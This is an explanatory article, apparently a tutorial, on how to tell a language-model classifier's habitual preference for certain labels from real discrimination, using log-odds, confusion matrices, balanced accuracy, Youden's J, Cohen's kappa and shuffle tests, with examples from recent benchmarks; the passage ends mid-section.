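# Label preference in language-model classifiers: telling real discrimination from a habit of giving certain answers

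## How a language model classifies, and what it means to favour a label

A classifier sorts items into a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, or patients into sick and healthy. The answers it can give are called labels. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this sorting. Evaluators usually measure how well a model does by its accuracy, the share of items it gets right.

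A model can be accurate because its answers follow what it reads, or because it tends to give one particular label and that label happens to be correct for many of the test items. This tendency is a *label preference*. Answering differently when the correct answer differs is *discrimination*, used here in its older sense of telling things apart, not of treating people unfairly. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on a benchmark of 105 decision tasks, which include judging whether a message is phishing and whether a software agent has completed its task. A model that answers "complete" out of habit will score well on any test where most of the agents did complete their tasks.

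### From prompt to label

Conventional text classifiers learn from a large set of texts that people have already labelled. A language model can classify without such a set, but it needs a prompt, which is the text it receives as input. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) describes the usual prompt, in which a system message states the task, the possible classes and the answer format, and a user message supplies the item to classify. In the paper's experiments, the item was a scientific article, and the question was whether it belonged in a review of a particular class of drugs. A prompt with no solved examples is called zero-shot, and one that includes a few texts with their correct classes is called few-shot.

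The *true label* of an item is the answer that counts as correct, and its authority depends on where it comes from. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, some true labels come from running a program's tests and others from human annotators. For the annotated items, "true" means only that the label matches the annotators' answer.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, write the whole procedure in one line. Let $x$ be the item, $C$ the context (instructions plus any solved examples) and $Y$ the set of labels. The model's answer is

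$$\arg\max_{y \in Y}\; p(y \mid x, C),$$

the label with the highest probability, given the context and the item. Such label probabilities exist because a language model works by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next.

An evaluator can let the model write and then look for a label in the text. Or the evaluator can end the prompt exactly where the answer should begin and compare the probabilities of the label tokens at that point, before the model has written anything. Chen and colleagues did this with open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. If $z_k$ is the logarithm of the probability of label $k$, they computed

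$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which rescales the label probabilities so that they sum to one. Closed models often do not offer these numbers. The team behind *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could get them for GPT-4o but not for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models in its tests. Chen and colleagues had closed models write down a number for each option and rescaled those instead. A number that a model writes about its answer and the probability of the answer token are different quantities, and nothing guarantees that they agree.

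When a model doesn't start its answer with a label, the labels' probabilities at the first token are small and may be a poor guide to the answer it eventually gives. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes models that open with a phrase like "I believe the answer is A". In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and added up the probabilities each model gave to the two answer words. Where the sum fell below 30 percent, Laubrock left the condition out of the statistical comparisons.

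### A constant and a part that varies

With two labels, say "yes" and "no", a single number per item carries all the information. It is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two label probabilities:

$$L(x) = \ln \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid x, C)}{p(\text{no} \mid x, C)}.$$

Even probabilities give 0. A "yes" at 0.9 against a "no" at 0.1 gives ln 9, about 2.2, and the reverse gives −2.2. The model answers "yes" whenever $L(x)$ is above zero. Now split the log-odds in two:

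$$L(x) = b + e(x).$$

The constant $b$ is the label preference, and it is the same for every item in the test. The term $e(x)$ varies with the input. A model discriminates to the extent that $e(x)$ is higher on items whose true label is "yes" than on items whose true label is "no". If $e(x)$ rises with the length of a text, and length is unrelated to the true label, the model's answers will vary with length, but this variation is not discrimination.

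The split is not unique, since one could add 1 to $b$ and subtract 1 from every $e(x)$. The common convention is to fix it by making $e(x)$ average zero over a set in which both true labels are equally frequent. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, reason this way when they describe a model without bias as one whose average log-probabilities are equal across the options on balanced data. But if the "no" items in a test are more clear-cut than the "yes" items, the average shifts towards "no", and some of the apparent preference is due to the items.

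Another way to isolate label preference is to use items that carry no evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) write a model's log-ratios as a constant, plus a term for the evidence in the prompt, plus noise. This is the same split, extended to allow more than two labels. They then asked three small models how far someone had shifted the letters of a coded message along the alphabet. The messages were random strings, so they gave no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts. The models still favoured some shifts, and with no evidence term, only the constant, $b$, could produce this pattern. Gemma 3 4B put most of its weight around a single shift, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its weight more widely and leaned towards larger shifts.

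The value of $b$ is constant across the items of one test, under one prompt, but may be quite different in another. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave the model GPT-J strings of random words in place of tweets and asked for the label "hate" or "neutral". With random English words, the model favoured neither label. With random words from the hate-speech dataset itself, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, log-odds of about 2.9, although the jumbled words made no hateful statement.

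### Right answers from either part

Two hypothetical models classify 100 items, 90 with the true label "no" and 10 with the true label "yes". Model A has $b = -4$, and its $e(x)$ varies between −1 and 1 independently of the true label. Its log-odds never rise above −3, so it always answers "no" and gets 90 items right. Model B has $b = 0$. Its $e(x)$ is 2 on nine of the ten "yes" items and −2 on 81 of the 90 "no" items, with the wrong sign on the rest, so it also gets 90 right. If the proportions were reversed, with 90 "yes" items and 10 "no" items, Model B would still get 90 right, but Model A would get only 10.

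A preference can also hide discrimination. Bhatt and Ivanova gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, reading questions such as "Julie travelled to the park. Is Julie in the bedroom?" Half the correct answers were "yes". The model scored 59.0 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their measure of bias for this run was 0.410, which means that the model gave one of its two answers about 91 percent of the time. With that split on balanced data, 59 percent is the highest possible score, so the rarer answer must have been right almost every time it appeared. When Bhatt and Ivanova subtracted the model's average preference from its log-probabilities, accuracy rose by 28.9 points.

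The limiting case needs an exact statement. With no discrimination, $e(x)$ has the same distribution on items of either true label. The answer depends only on whether $b + e(x)$ is above zero, so it is statistically independent of the true label:

$$P(\text{answer} = a \mid \text{true label} = y) = P(\text{answer} = a) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

A constant responder gives every item the same label, so its answers don't depend on the true labels. The same is true of answers chosen by coin toss. In both cases, each row of a confusion matrix, which counts the answers for one true label, shows the same proportions apart from chance variation.

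Answers can be independent of the true label even when the log-odds behind them are not, because a large $b$ may keep every item on the same side of zero. Laubrock found that in 23 of 36 combinations of model and text collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts. The log-odds still varied, and in several models they differed between human and AI texts (often in the wrong direction), but someone with only the written answers could not see this.

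### The names for it

Reif and Schwartz call the phenomenon *label bias* and define it as "a strong, undesirable preference towards predicting certain answers over others". Formally, they describe it as a tendency to assign certain answers a higher probability regardless of the item $x$. They found it in every setting they tried, across 279 tasks and ten models, though the models were small by present standards (7 to 40 billion parameters).

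Other papers use different terms for this lean. Bhatt and Ivanova call it *response bias*, a term from psychology, and Cheng and colleagues call it a *latent prior*. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that Laubrock draws on, describes the lean by a *criterion*, the threshold between two answers, and measures discrimination separately, as *sensitivity*. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the term *answer bias* and reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

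Some of the names imply more than the definition does. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) ties label bias to the lexical properties of the labels, which is a theory of the cause. Survey researchers use *acquiescence* for people's tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, so the word suggests a motive. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids it because a model can favour the token "yes" without tending to agree with anything.

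### Unfairness, overconfidence and honest base rates

Most of the confusion comes from the word "bias", which in much writing on AI means unfair treatment of social groups. Label preference is a separate matter. A lending classifier that rejects every applicant has an extreme label preference but treats all groups alike. One that approves half of all applicants, but hardly any from one group, may have no label preference and still be grossly unfair. Both issues can arise in a single experiment. Cheng and colleagues used questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, in which the context leaves the answer open and "unknown" is correct. Gemma 3 1B often gave the stereotyped answer and its opposite similar probabilities, so it showed no strong bias against any group, but it leaned away from one kind of answer by failing to put most of its probability on "unknown".

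Cheng and colleagues describe this reluctance to abstain as overconfidence. The word more usually means a gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right, which also differs from a preference. Overconfidence in this sense multiplies the log-odds. Multiplying them all by 3, for example, raises a probability of 0.73 to 0.95 but changes no answer, because no log-odds crosses zero. A preference adds a constant to the log-odds, and adding 3 flips every item between −3 and 0 from "no" to "yes". A preference can be total even when the model has hardly any confidence. Reif and Schwartz point out that a 55 to 45 split in favour of one label determines every answer if it recurs on every item. Standard calibration scores do not show which of the two is present. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, objects that they combine how well a model tells its correct answers from its incorrect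 ones with how confidently it tends to respond.

A justified prior is the hardest case to distinguish from habit. Suppose a disease affects one patient in a thousand, and a symptom is 50 times as common among the sick as among the healthy. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of disease for a patient with the symptom are the log-odds before the examination plus the logarithm of 50, or −6.9 + 3.9 = −3.0, a probability of about 5 percent. A doctor would be right to tell this patient "probably not", and may go years without making the diagnosis. This is the same sum as before, with $b = -6.9$, so we cannot tell from the formula alone that the doctor's constant reflects good judgment and Model A's reflects habit.

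A lean towards one label is reasonable if $b$ fits the base rate, the share of cases that really have the label, and changes when the base rate does. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the doctor's $b$ should go to zero. Fei and colleagues describe a different kind of lean. A language model that has to label patients "sick" or "healthy" may favour "sick" because medical language mostly occurs in writing about ill people. That lean reflects what people write about, not how many patients are sick. Reif and Schwartz's definition makes this distinction only through the word "undesirable", and a test can obscure it. Evaluators like balanced test sets, but a model that leans towards "not phishing" on a set that is half phishing may be applying a sensible expectation about ordinary mail, which nobody told it to drop.

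One can tell it, and see what happens. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt stating that 20 percent of the texts in the study came from an AI, or that 80 percent did. An ideal observer who trusts the sentence would shift the log-odds of every text by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77.$$

Six base models, trained only to continue text, shifted their log-odds by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, at most about half of the 2.77 that the sentence called for. After the further training that turns such models into assistants, five of the six overshot, with shifts of 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the overshoot arose because the assistants gave more extreme log-odds for everything, including the texts. Laubrock also treats 2.77 as a reference point, not as a norm that every sensible judge must meet. But the shift also depended on wording. Naming the human share first cut the Gemma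 3 4B assistant's shift from 10.65 to 5.61. Reversing the order of two percentages doesn't change the base rate, so a model whose shift nearly halves as a result is not using a base rate in the ordinary sense.

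## Confusion matrices and per-label accuracy

Evaluators often record only a model's answers, not the log-odds behind them. A confusion matrix of those answers, with separate counts for each true label, can still reveal a label preference.

Suppose three new models, A, B and C, answer the same 200 questions. The correct answer is "yes" for 100 of them and "no" for the other 100. Their confusion matrices, stacked, look like this:

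| Model | True label | Answered "yes" | Answered "no" | Per-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| A | no | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| B | yes | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| B | no | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| C | yes | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| C | no | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Each row covers the items with one true label, and the two middle columns split them by the model's answer. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) instead puts the model's answers in the rows and the true labels in the columns, so comparing matrices from different papers requires checking their headings first.

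The last column is *per-label accuracy*, the number of correct answers in a row divided by the row's total. Machine-learning researchers call it recall. Medical statisticians call it sensitivity when the true label is "yes" and specificity when it is "no". This sensitivity is unrelated to the signal detection measure of the same name.

A and B both get 120 of the 200 questions right (60 percent). But 70 of A's 80 errors are "yes" answers where the correct answer was "no", while B makes 40 errors of each kind. C gives the same answer every time and scores 50 percent.

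Although A leans strongly towards "yes", its answers still depend weakly on the true label. It answers "yes" to 90 percent of the "yes" items and to 70 percent of the "no" items. Reading down the columns, A's "yes" is right 90 times out of 160, or 56 percent, and its "no" is right 30 times out of 40, or 75 percent, so the answer it rarely gives is more reliable on these items. These column figures, called precision, depend on the mix of items. With 180 "yes" items and 20 "no" items, the same per-label accuracies would make A's "yes" right 92 percent of the time and its "no" only 25 percent.

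A's pattern is common among models that grade other models' output (LLM-as-a-judge). *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes such judges as good at accepting correct outputs and poor at rejecting incorrect ones, and calls this "agreeableness bias". Majority voting among several judges did not fix the bias; if all the judges share it, the majority will too.

### How the share of "yes" answers follows the truth

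The *predicted share* of a label is the share of items that the model gives that label. The predicted share of "yes" is 80 percent for A, 50 percent for B and 100 percent for C. Half the items in this test are "yes" items, so it is easy to see that A and C answer "yes" too often. On an unbalanced test, a high share of "yes" answers may simply reflect a high share of "yes" items.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show how the two are related. Let $r_{\text{yes}}$ and $r_{\text{no}}$ be the per-label accuracies and $\pi$ the base rate of "yes". The model answers "yes" to a fraction $r_{\text{yes}}$ of the "yes" items and, wrongly, to a fraction $1 - r_{\text{no}}$ of the "no" items. Its predicted share of "yes" is therefore

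$$r_{\text{yes}}\,\pi + (1 - r_{\text{no}})(1 - \pi) \;=\; (1 - r_{\text{no}}) + (r_{\text{yes}} + r_{\text{no}} - 1)\,\pi .$$

This is a straight line in $\pi$. For A it is $0.7 + 0.2\pi$, so A would answer "yes" 70 percent of the time on a test with only "no" items and 90 percent of the time on a test with only "yes" items. The line for B is $0.4 + 0.2\pi$, which is lower but equally steep, and the line for C is flat at 1.

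The slope of the line is *Youden's J*:

$$J = r_{\text{yes}} + r_{\text{no}} - 1 .$$

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, proposed an index, J, to compare how well medical tests discriminate between sick and healthy people. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 when the answers are independent of the true label. It is negative if the model answers "yes" more often when the true label is "no" than when it is "yes". A and B both have a J of 0.2, and C has a J of 0.

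A preference for "yes" can also be hidden in the totals. At a base rate of 87.5 percent, the straight line gives A a predicted share of 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.875, which is also 87.5 percent. Someone who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong, although A would still be answering "yes" to 70 percent of the "no" items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same effect in a judge that accepts 30 percent of incorrect responses and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75 percent and understates it when the true accuracy is higher. A judge that always answers "correct" would report an accuracy of 100 percent for every model.

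### What single scores conceal

*Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the per-label accuracies. With two labels, it equals $(J + 1)/2$ and is what ordinary accuracy would be if both labels were equally frequent. The function *balanced_accuracy_score* in the machine-learning library scikit-learn computes it for any number of labels and can rescale it so that random performance scores 0. With two labels, the rescaled score is J.

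Unlike accuracy, balanced accuracy doesn't change with the base rate, provided the items within each label stay equally hard. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. The stricter judge caught 63 of the 83 but also flagged 133 of the 917 harmless responses. The lenient judge caught 47 and flagged 69 harmless responses. Because most responses are harmless, the lenient judge has higher accuracy, 90 percent against 85, even though the strict judge has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75.

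The paper prefers the strict judge because its aim is to compare models. If one model breaks the rule 10 percentage points more often than another, the strict judge will show a gap of about 6 points on average and the lenient judge about 5, since J is the slope of the measured rate against the true rate. In a simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked the models 75 percent of the time, against 68 percent for accuracy. However, the simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half the judges had a negative J, which is rare in real judges.

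The lenient judge might be better for another purpose. Balanced accuracy gives the 83 violations the same total weight as the 917 harmless responses, so one missed violation counts as much as about 11 false alarms. That weighting may be right for a safety team that can review every flag, but it is a choice about how much each kind of error matters, and reporting balanced accuracy alone leaves that choice unstated.

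Balanced accuracy and J also don't show the direction of the errors, which is why A and B tie on both. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a textbook chapter, describes two medical tests with a J of 0.6. One detects 90 percent of the sick and clears 70 percent of the healthy, while the other detects 70 percent of the sick and clears 90 percent of the healthy.

The popular F1 score does worse here. It combines the precision and recall of one label, usually "yes", and ignores correct "no" answers. If $TP$ is the number of correct "yes" answers, $FP$ the number of wrong "yes" answers and $FN$ the number of "yes" items the model missed, F1 is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$. F1 is 0.60 for B and 0.67 for C, so C, which answers "yes" to everything, scores higher than B, which can partly tell the questions apart.

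Taking the *minimum* of the per-label accuracies makes a lean costly. The minimum is 0.30 for A, 0.60 for B and 0 for C:

| Model | Accuracy | Predicted share of "yes" | Balanced accuracy | J | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With two labels, a little algebra shows what the minimum is made of:

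$$\min(r_{\text{yes}}, r_{\text{no}}) = \text{balanced accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|r_{\text{yes}} - r_{\text{no}}| .$$

The first term reflects discrimination and the second penalizes a lean toward one label, so a low minimum can come from poor discrimination, a strong lean or both. A coin gets 0.5 on each label, so its minimum is 0.5. That is well above A's 0.30, even though A's answers carry some information about the questions and the coin's carry none. The minimum is useful if a model has to be reliable on both labels, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can tell them apart.

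### Inferences with "probably" and "might"

Hasan, Greff and Grissom, in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, built an evaluation around this minimum, which they call the *competence floor*. Their 14,320 prompts test whether models can reason with words like "probably", "might" and "must". Ten of the 13 inference patterns are valid. For example, if someone must be at a party, they will probably be there. The other three are invalid, such as the step from "might" to "probably".

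The prompts also vary the question. An affirmative question asks whether the conclusion is true, and a negated one asks whether it is false. Crossing validity with negation gives four cells:

| | Affirmative question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | "yes" is correct | "no" is correct |
| Invalid inference | "no" is correct | "yes" is correct |

The accuracy on "yes" items is the mean of the two cells where "yes" is correct, and likewise for "no". Averaging the cells gives valid and invalid patterns equal weight, even though valid patterns are far more numerous. Because validity is crossed with question wording, "yes" doesn't always mean accepting an inference. A model that accepted every conclusion would answer "yes" to the affirmative questions and "no" to the negated ones. It would score 50% on both "yes" and "no" items and show no preference for either word.

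Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the level of a coin, and 11 were below 0.3. The table gives six of the models, with J worked out from the four cells:

| Model | Valid, affirmative | Valid, negated | Invalid, affirmative | Invalid, negated | J | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | 0.55 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.892 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.248 | 0.39 | 0.570 |
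| Gemma 3 12B | 0.812 | 0.620 | 0.449 | 0.224 | 0.05 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.445 | 0.435 | 0.504 | 0.544 | −0.04 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.710 | 0.887 | 0.239 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.997 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.878 | 0.03 | 0.095 |

Qwen3 0.6B is a real counterpart to the invented model C. It answered "yes" almost every time, so it got 94 percent of the "yes" items right and under 10 percent of the "no" items. Its overall accuracy was 54.8 percent, which could be mistaken for a weak ability to tell the two labels apart.

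Llama 3.1 8B has hardly any lean and an overall accuracy of 46.3 percent, but these figures don't establish that it was guessing evenly, because 14.3 percent of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no" and the scoring counts those as wrong. Among the replies that did choose an answer, about 54 percent were right. If the non-answers were spread evenly over the cells, leaving them out would raise its floor to about 0.55, above the line. Leaving them out isn't obviously fairer, since a model could then improve its score by refusing the hard questions. A confusion matrix with a third column for non-answers shows them separately, so there is no need to choose between leaving them out and counting them as wrong. This column is even more useful for DeepSeek-R1 7B, which gave no usable answer 61.5 percent of the time. Its floor of 0.001 reflects both those failures and an extreme preference for "yes".

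Ranking models by the minimum can put a model with a lower J above one with a higher J. Gemma 3 12B clears the floor with a J of only 0.05, which means its answers are almost independent of the correct ones. GPT-5.4-mini has a J five times as high but fails because it leans towards "no". The paper's strong correlation (−0.82) between the floor and the size of a model's lean is also partly a result of arithmetic, because the floor equals balanced accuracy minus half the lean.

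Many of the strongest models' errors were on the negated questions. Gemma 4 31B got about 98 percent of the affirmative ones right whether the inference was valid or not. Accuracy was lowest on "Does it not follow that...?", which can be a neutral question or a rhetorical one that invites agreement. If it is read rhetorically, "yes" means that the conclusion does follow, but the scoring allows only the neutral reading. Pooled over all models, accuracy on this wording was 29 percent, against 49 to 58 percent for the other four negated wordings, and Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each dropped by 60 points or more.

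The ambiguous wording can't explain all the errors. It makes up a fifth of the negated questions, so even if Gemma 4 31B got every one of them wrong, its accuracy on the rest of the invalid, negated cell would be at most 47 percent. Part of the remaining problem may be the answer key. Suppose we know only that Savir might be at the party, and the question is whether it is *false* that Savir will probably be there. The benchmark counts "yes" as correct, but "might" leaves the matter open, and a careful reasoner could refuse to call the statement false. Asking whether it is *invalid to conclude* that Savir will probably be there avoids this difficulty, because it clearly is invalid. Gemma 4 31B scored essentially 100 percent on questions about what it is valid or invalid to conclude, and 85 to 88 percent on those about what is true, correct or probable. GPT-oss 120B doesn't fit this explanation,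 because its worst form apart from "follow" was "valid to conclude".

The affirmative questions avoid both problems. Hasan and colleagues recomputed the floor from them alone, and 10 of the 29 models passed. Gemma 3 12B no longer passed, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 E4B now did. Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.03. Many models therefore favour one answer even without the negated questions, but those questions largely account for the modest floors of the strongest models. Hasan and colleagues also tried removing two valid patterns that a logician might dispute, and still only nine models passed.

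All these scores are for direct answers, with reasoning switched off in Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 and set to its lowest level in the GPT-oss models. For the open models, the first answer token counted as the answer. A model that can work through an inference before replying may do much better, and these results can't show whether it would still favor certain labels.

Per-label accuracy is an average, so it can hide large differences between items with the same true label. One invalid pattern in the benchmark goes from "A is probable" and "B is probable" to "A and B are probable together". Qwen3 14B rejected this inference every time when the prompt was about two people attending the same event, but only 4 percent of the time when it was about one person doing two things. The correct answer was "no" in both cases, so a fixed preference for one answer can't explain the difference.

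### More than two labels

With $n$ labels, the confusion matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and balanced accuracy is still the mean of the per-label accuracies. A classifier that always gives the same label is right on every item with that label and wrong on all the others, so its balanced accuracy is $1/n$. Opitz points out that any classifier that guesses without looking at the items has the same expected balanced accuracy, whatever mix of labels it uses.

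The mean can also hide low accuracy on one label when accuracy on the others is high. Opitz re-examined a 2017 contest in which systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. One of the two joint winners had per-label accuracies of 87.8, 51.4 and 65.2 percent. The fifth-placed system had 69.8, 64.0 and 66.8. The winner had the higher balanced accuracy, 68.1 against 66.9, but the fifth-placed system had the higher overall accuracy and a far better minimum. Its geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three figures) was also slightly higher, because a single low figure lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean. Opitz advises printing all the per-label accuracies when there are few enough labels.

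To do that, one has to match the model's label with the true label on every item. Some studies report only how often each label occurs. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments by topic and sentiment, and for whether they were hateful or sarcastic. Human annotators labelled 500 of the comments for comparison. These are some of the counts:

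| Label | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Humans | Mean of models ÷ humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other (topic) | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 291 | 1.2 |
| Neutral | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 316 | 1.2 |
| Negative | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 | 90 | 0.8 |
| Hateful | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 46 | 0.3 |
| Sarcastic | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 35 | 0.4 |

The last column is what the authors call the bias ratio:

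$$\text{bias ratio} = \frac{\text{average number of times the models gave the label}}{\text{number of times humans gave it}} .$$

A ratio above 1 means the models, on average, use the label more than people do. They overuse "other" and "neutral" and underuse "hateful" and "sarcastic". The prompt may have encouraged this. The guidelines told annotators to fall back on "other", "neutral" and "no" in unclear cases, and the models' prompt added an instruction to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. All four models had the same instructions, so we can't tell from the counts how much the models would favour these labels without those instructions.

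Averaging over models can also hide large differences between them. Claude used "other" and "neutral" 0.58 and 0.55 times as often as the human annotators did, while the other three models used them about one and a half times as often. One model gave the label "negative" 231 times and the other three gave it about 24 times each, yet the average ratio to human use was 0.8, which looks like fairly good agreement.

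Even for a single model, a ratio of 1 doesn't show that it labelled the right items. The invented model B gives "yes" 100 times on a test with 100 "yes" items. Its ratio is 1 for both labels, but it gets 40 percent of the items wrong. In the Bengali data, Claude called 33 comments sarcastic and the humans 35, a ratio of 0.94. Anywhere from none to all of Claude's 33 could be among the humans' 35. If Claude had picked 33 of the 500 comments at random, about two would have matched. The ratio uses only the row and column totals of the confusion matrix, and very different matrices can have the same totals.

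The totals limit how far a model's labels can agree with the human ones, so a ratio far from 1 is more informative than a ratio close to 1. Gemini called two comments sarcastic, so it found at most two of the 35 that people had marked. Grok used "other" 441 times and people used it 291 times, so Grok must have given that label to at least 150 comments that people had assigned to a definite topic.

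Pramanik and colleagues also report that the models missed 79 percent of the hateful comments and 75 percent of the sarcastic ones. These figures roughly match the result of subtracting the ratios in the paper's text, 0.20 and 0.25, from 1, so they seem to come from totals and not from comparing labels comment by comment. The counts in the table above give 70 and 61 percent. Either way, the subtraction assumes that the human annotators also labeled as hateful every comment that a model did. Each comment that only the model called hateful would make the real share of misses higher than the calculated one.

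## The accuracy that guessing would reach

A classifier that can't tell its classes apart still gets some items right. To interpret an accuracy, we first have to work out how many items guessing would get right, which depends on how we assume the guesser picks labels.

### Three guessers

Suppose a test has $n$ labels, and label $k$ has base rate $\pi_k$. A *uniform guesser* gives every label equally often and is right $1/n$ of the time, whatever the base rates. A *most-common-label guesser* always gives the label with the highest base rate, so its accuracy is $\max_k \pi_k$. Machine-learning researchers call this the majority-class baseline.

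A *matched guesser* copies the predicted shares of the model under test. If the model gives label $k$ to a share $q_k$ of the items, so does the guesser, but it hands the labels out blindly. Its answer is then independent of the true label, so the chance that an item has true label $k$ and also receives label $k$ is $\pi_k q_k$. Adding up over the labels gives its expected accuracy:

$$p_e = \sum_k \pi_k\, q_k .$$

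The other two guessers are special cases, with $q_k = 1/n$ for every label or $q_k = 1$ for the commonest one. Because $p_e$ is a weighted average of the base rates, it can never exceed the largest of them. A model that beats the commonest-label guesser by more than luck must therefore be discriminating, however strongly it leans. The converse fails, as models A, B and C from the previous section show if their test is 80 percent "yes" instead of half and half:

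| Model | Accuracy | Predicted share of "yes" | Uniform guesser | Commonest-label guesser | Matched guesser | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 86% | 50% | 80% | 71.6% | 0.23 |
| B | 60% | 56% | 50% | 80% | 53.6% | 0.14 |
| C | 80% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

C, which always gives the same label, has the highest accuracy of the three models. All three beat the uniform guesser, and none beats the guesser that always picks the most common label, so neither comparison separates C from A and B. Comparing each model with its matched guesser does separate them, because A and B each beat theirs by 6.4 points and C only ties.

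### Cohen's kappa

The last column expresses the same comparison as a single number. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same cases. With $p_o$ for the observed accuracy, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

the improvement over the matched guesser as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. For A this is (0.78 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or 0.064 / 0.284, about 0.23.

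It is no accident that A and B share the numerator 0.064. With two labels and a base rate $\pi$ for "yes", a few lines of algebra give

$$p_o - p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)\,J ,$$

and both models have a J of 0.2. Their kappas differ only in the denominator. A leans towards the label that happens to be common, so its matched guesser does well and leaves less room for improvement. If 80 percent of the items were "no" instead, A's kappa would drop to 0.10 while B's stayed at 0.14, and the ranking would reverse although neither model had changed. On a balanced test, kappa equals J.

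So kappa is a poor way to compare discrimination across tests with different base rates, and J is better for that. Kappa shows only whether a model did better on a particular test than it would have by guessing with the same label preferences, but it works for any number of labels.

### Shuffling the true labels

A model may also beat the matched guesser by luck. On the balanced set of 200 questions, A and B each got 120 right, while a matched guesser would get 100 on average. To see how often luck alone produces a gap that large, one can keep the model's answers fixed, repeatedly shuffle the true labels among the items, and count the matches each time. Shuffling keeps every base rate and predicted share the same but breaks any link between the answers and the true labels. The average accuracy over all possible shuffles is exactly $p_e$.

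The *p-value* is the share of several thousand shuffles that match or beat the real accuracy. For A, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 reaches 120 right answers, and for B about four in 1,000 do. For C, every shuffle gives 100 right answers, the same as the real labels, so the p-value is always 1 and the test can never show that C discriminates.

The chi-square test approximates this without a computer. If answers and true labels were independent, each cell of the confusion matrix should hold about

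$$E = \frac{\text{row total} \times \text{column total}}{\text{number of items}}$$

items. The statistic adds up $(O - E)^2 / E$ over the cells, where $O$ is the actual count. A gave 160 "yes" answers, so independence predicts 80 "yes" and 20 "no" in each row. Every cell is off by 10, which gives 100/80 twice and 100/20 twice, a total of 12.5. For B all four expected counts are 50, every cell is again off by 10, and the total is 8.0. In a table with two rows and two columns, chance exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so both results are hard to put down to luck. A's is the larger because a model that rarely answers "no" leaves the shuffles less room to vary.

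Chi-square grows with the number of items, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean good discrimination. Kim and Escobedo-Land (2015), in *OkCupid Data for Introductory Statistics and Data Science Courses*, searched 59,946 dating profiles for the word "football" and found it in 3.1 percent of the women's and 3.6 percent of the men's. Chi-square for this difference is 13, slightly more than A's, but using the word to classify profiles by sex gives a J of about 0.005, a fortieth of A's. Chi-square also doesn't depend on the direction of the association, so a model that reliably swapped the two labels would score as high as one that got them right.

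Both tests assume that the items are independent. Ten posts by one author are not independent, and treating them as ten separate chances to recognise that author's age makes a lucky score look less likely than it is.

### How many items of each label

The total number of items can be a misleading guide to how much a test can establish, because each per-label accuracy rests only on the items with that true label. With 100 items, the 95 percent margin of error on a per-label accuracy is up to 10 percentage points either way. Halving it takes 400. The uncertainty in J combines both labels:

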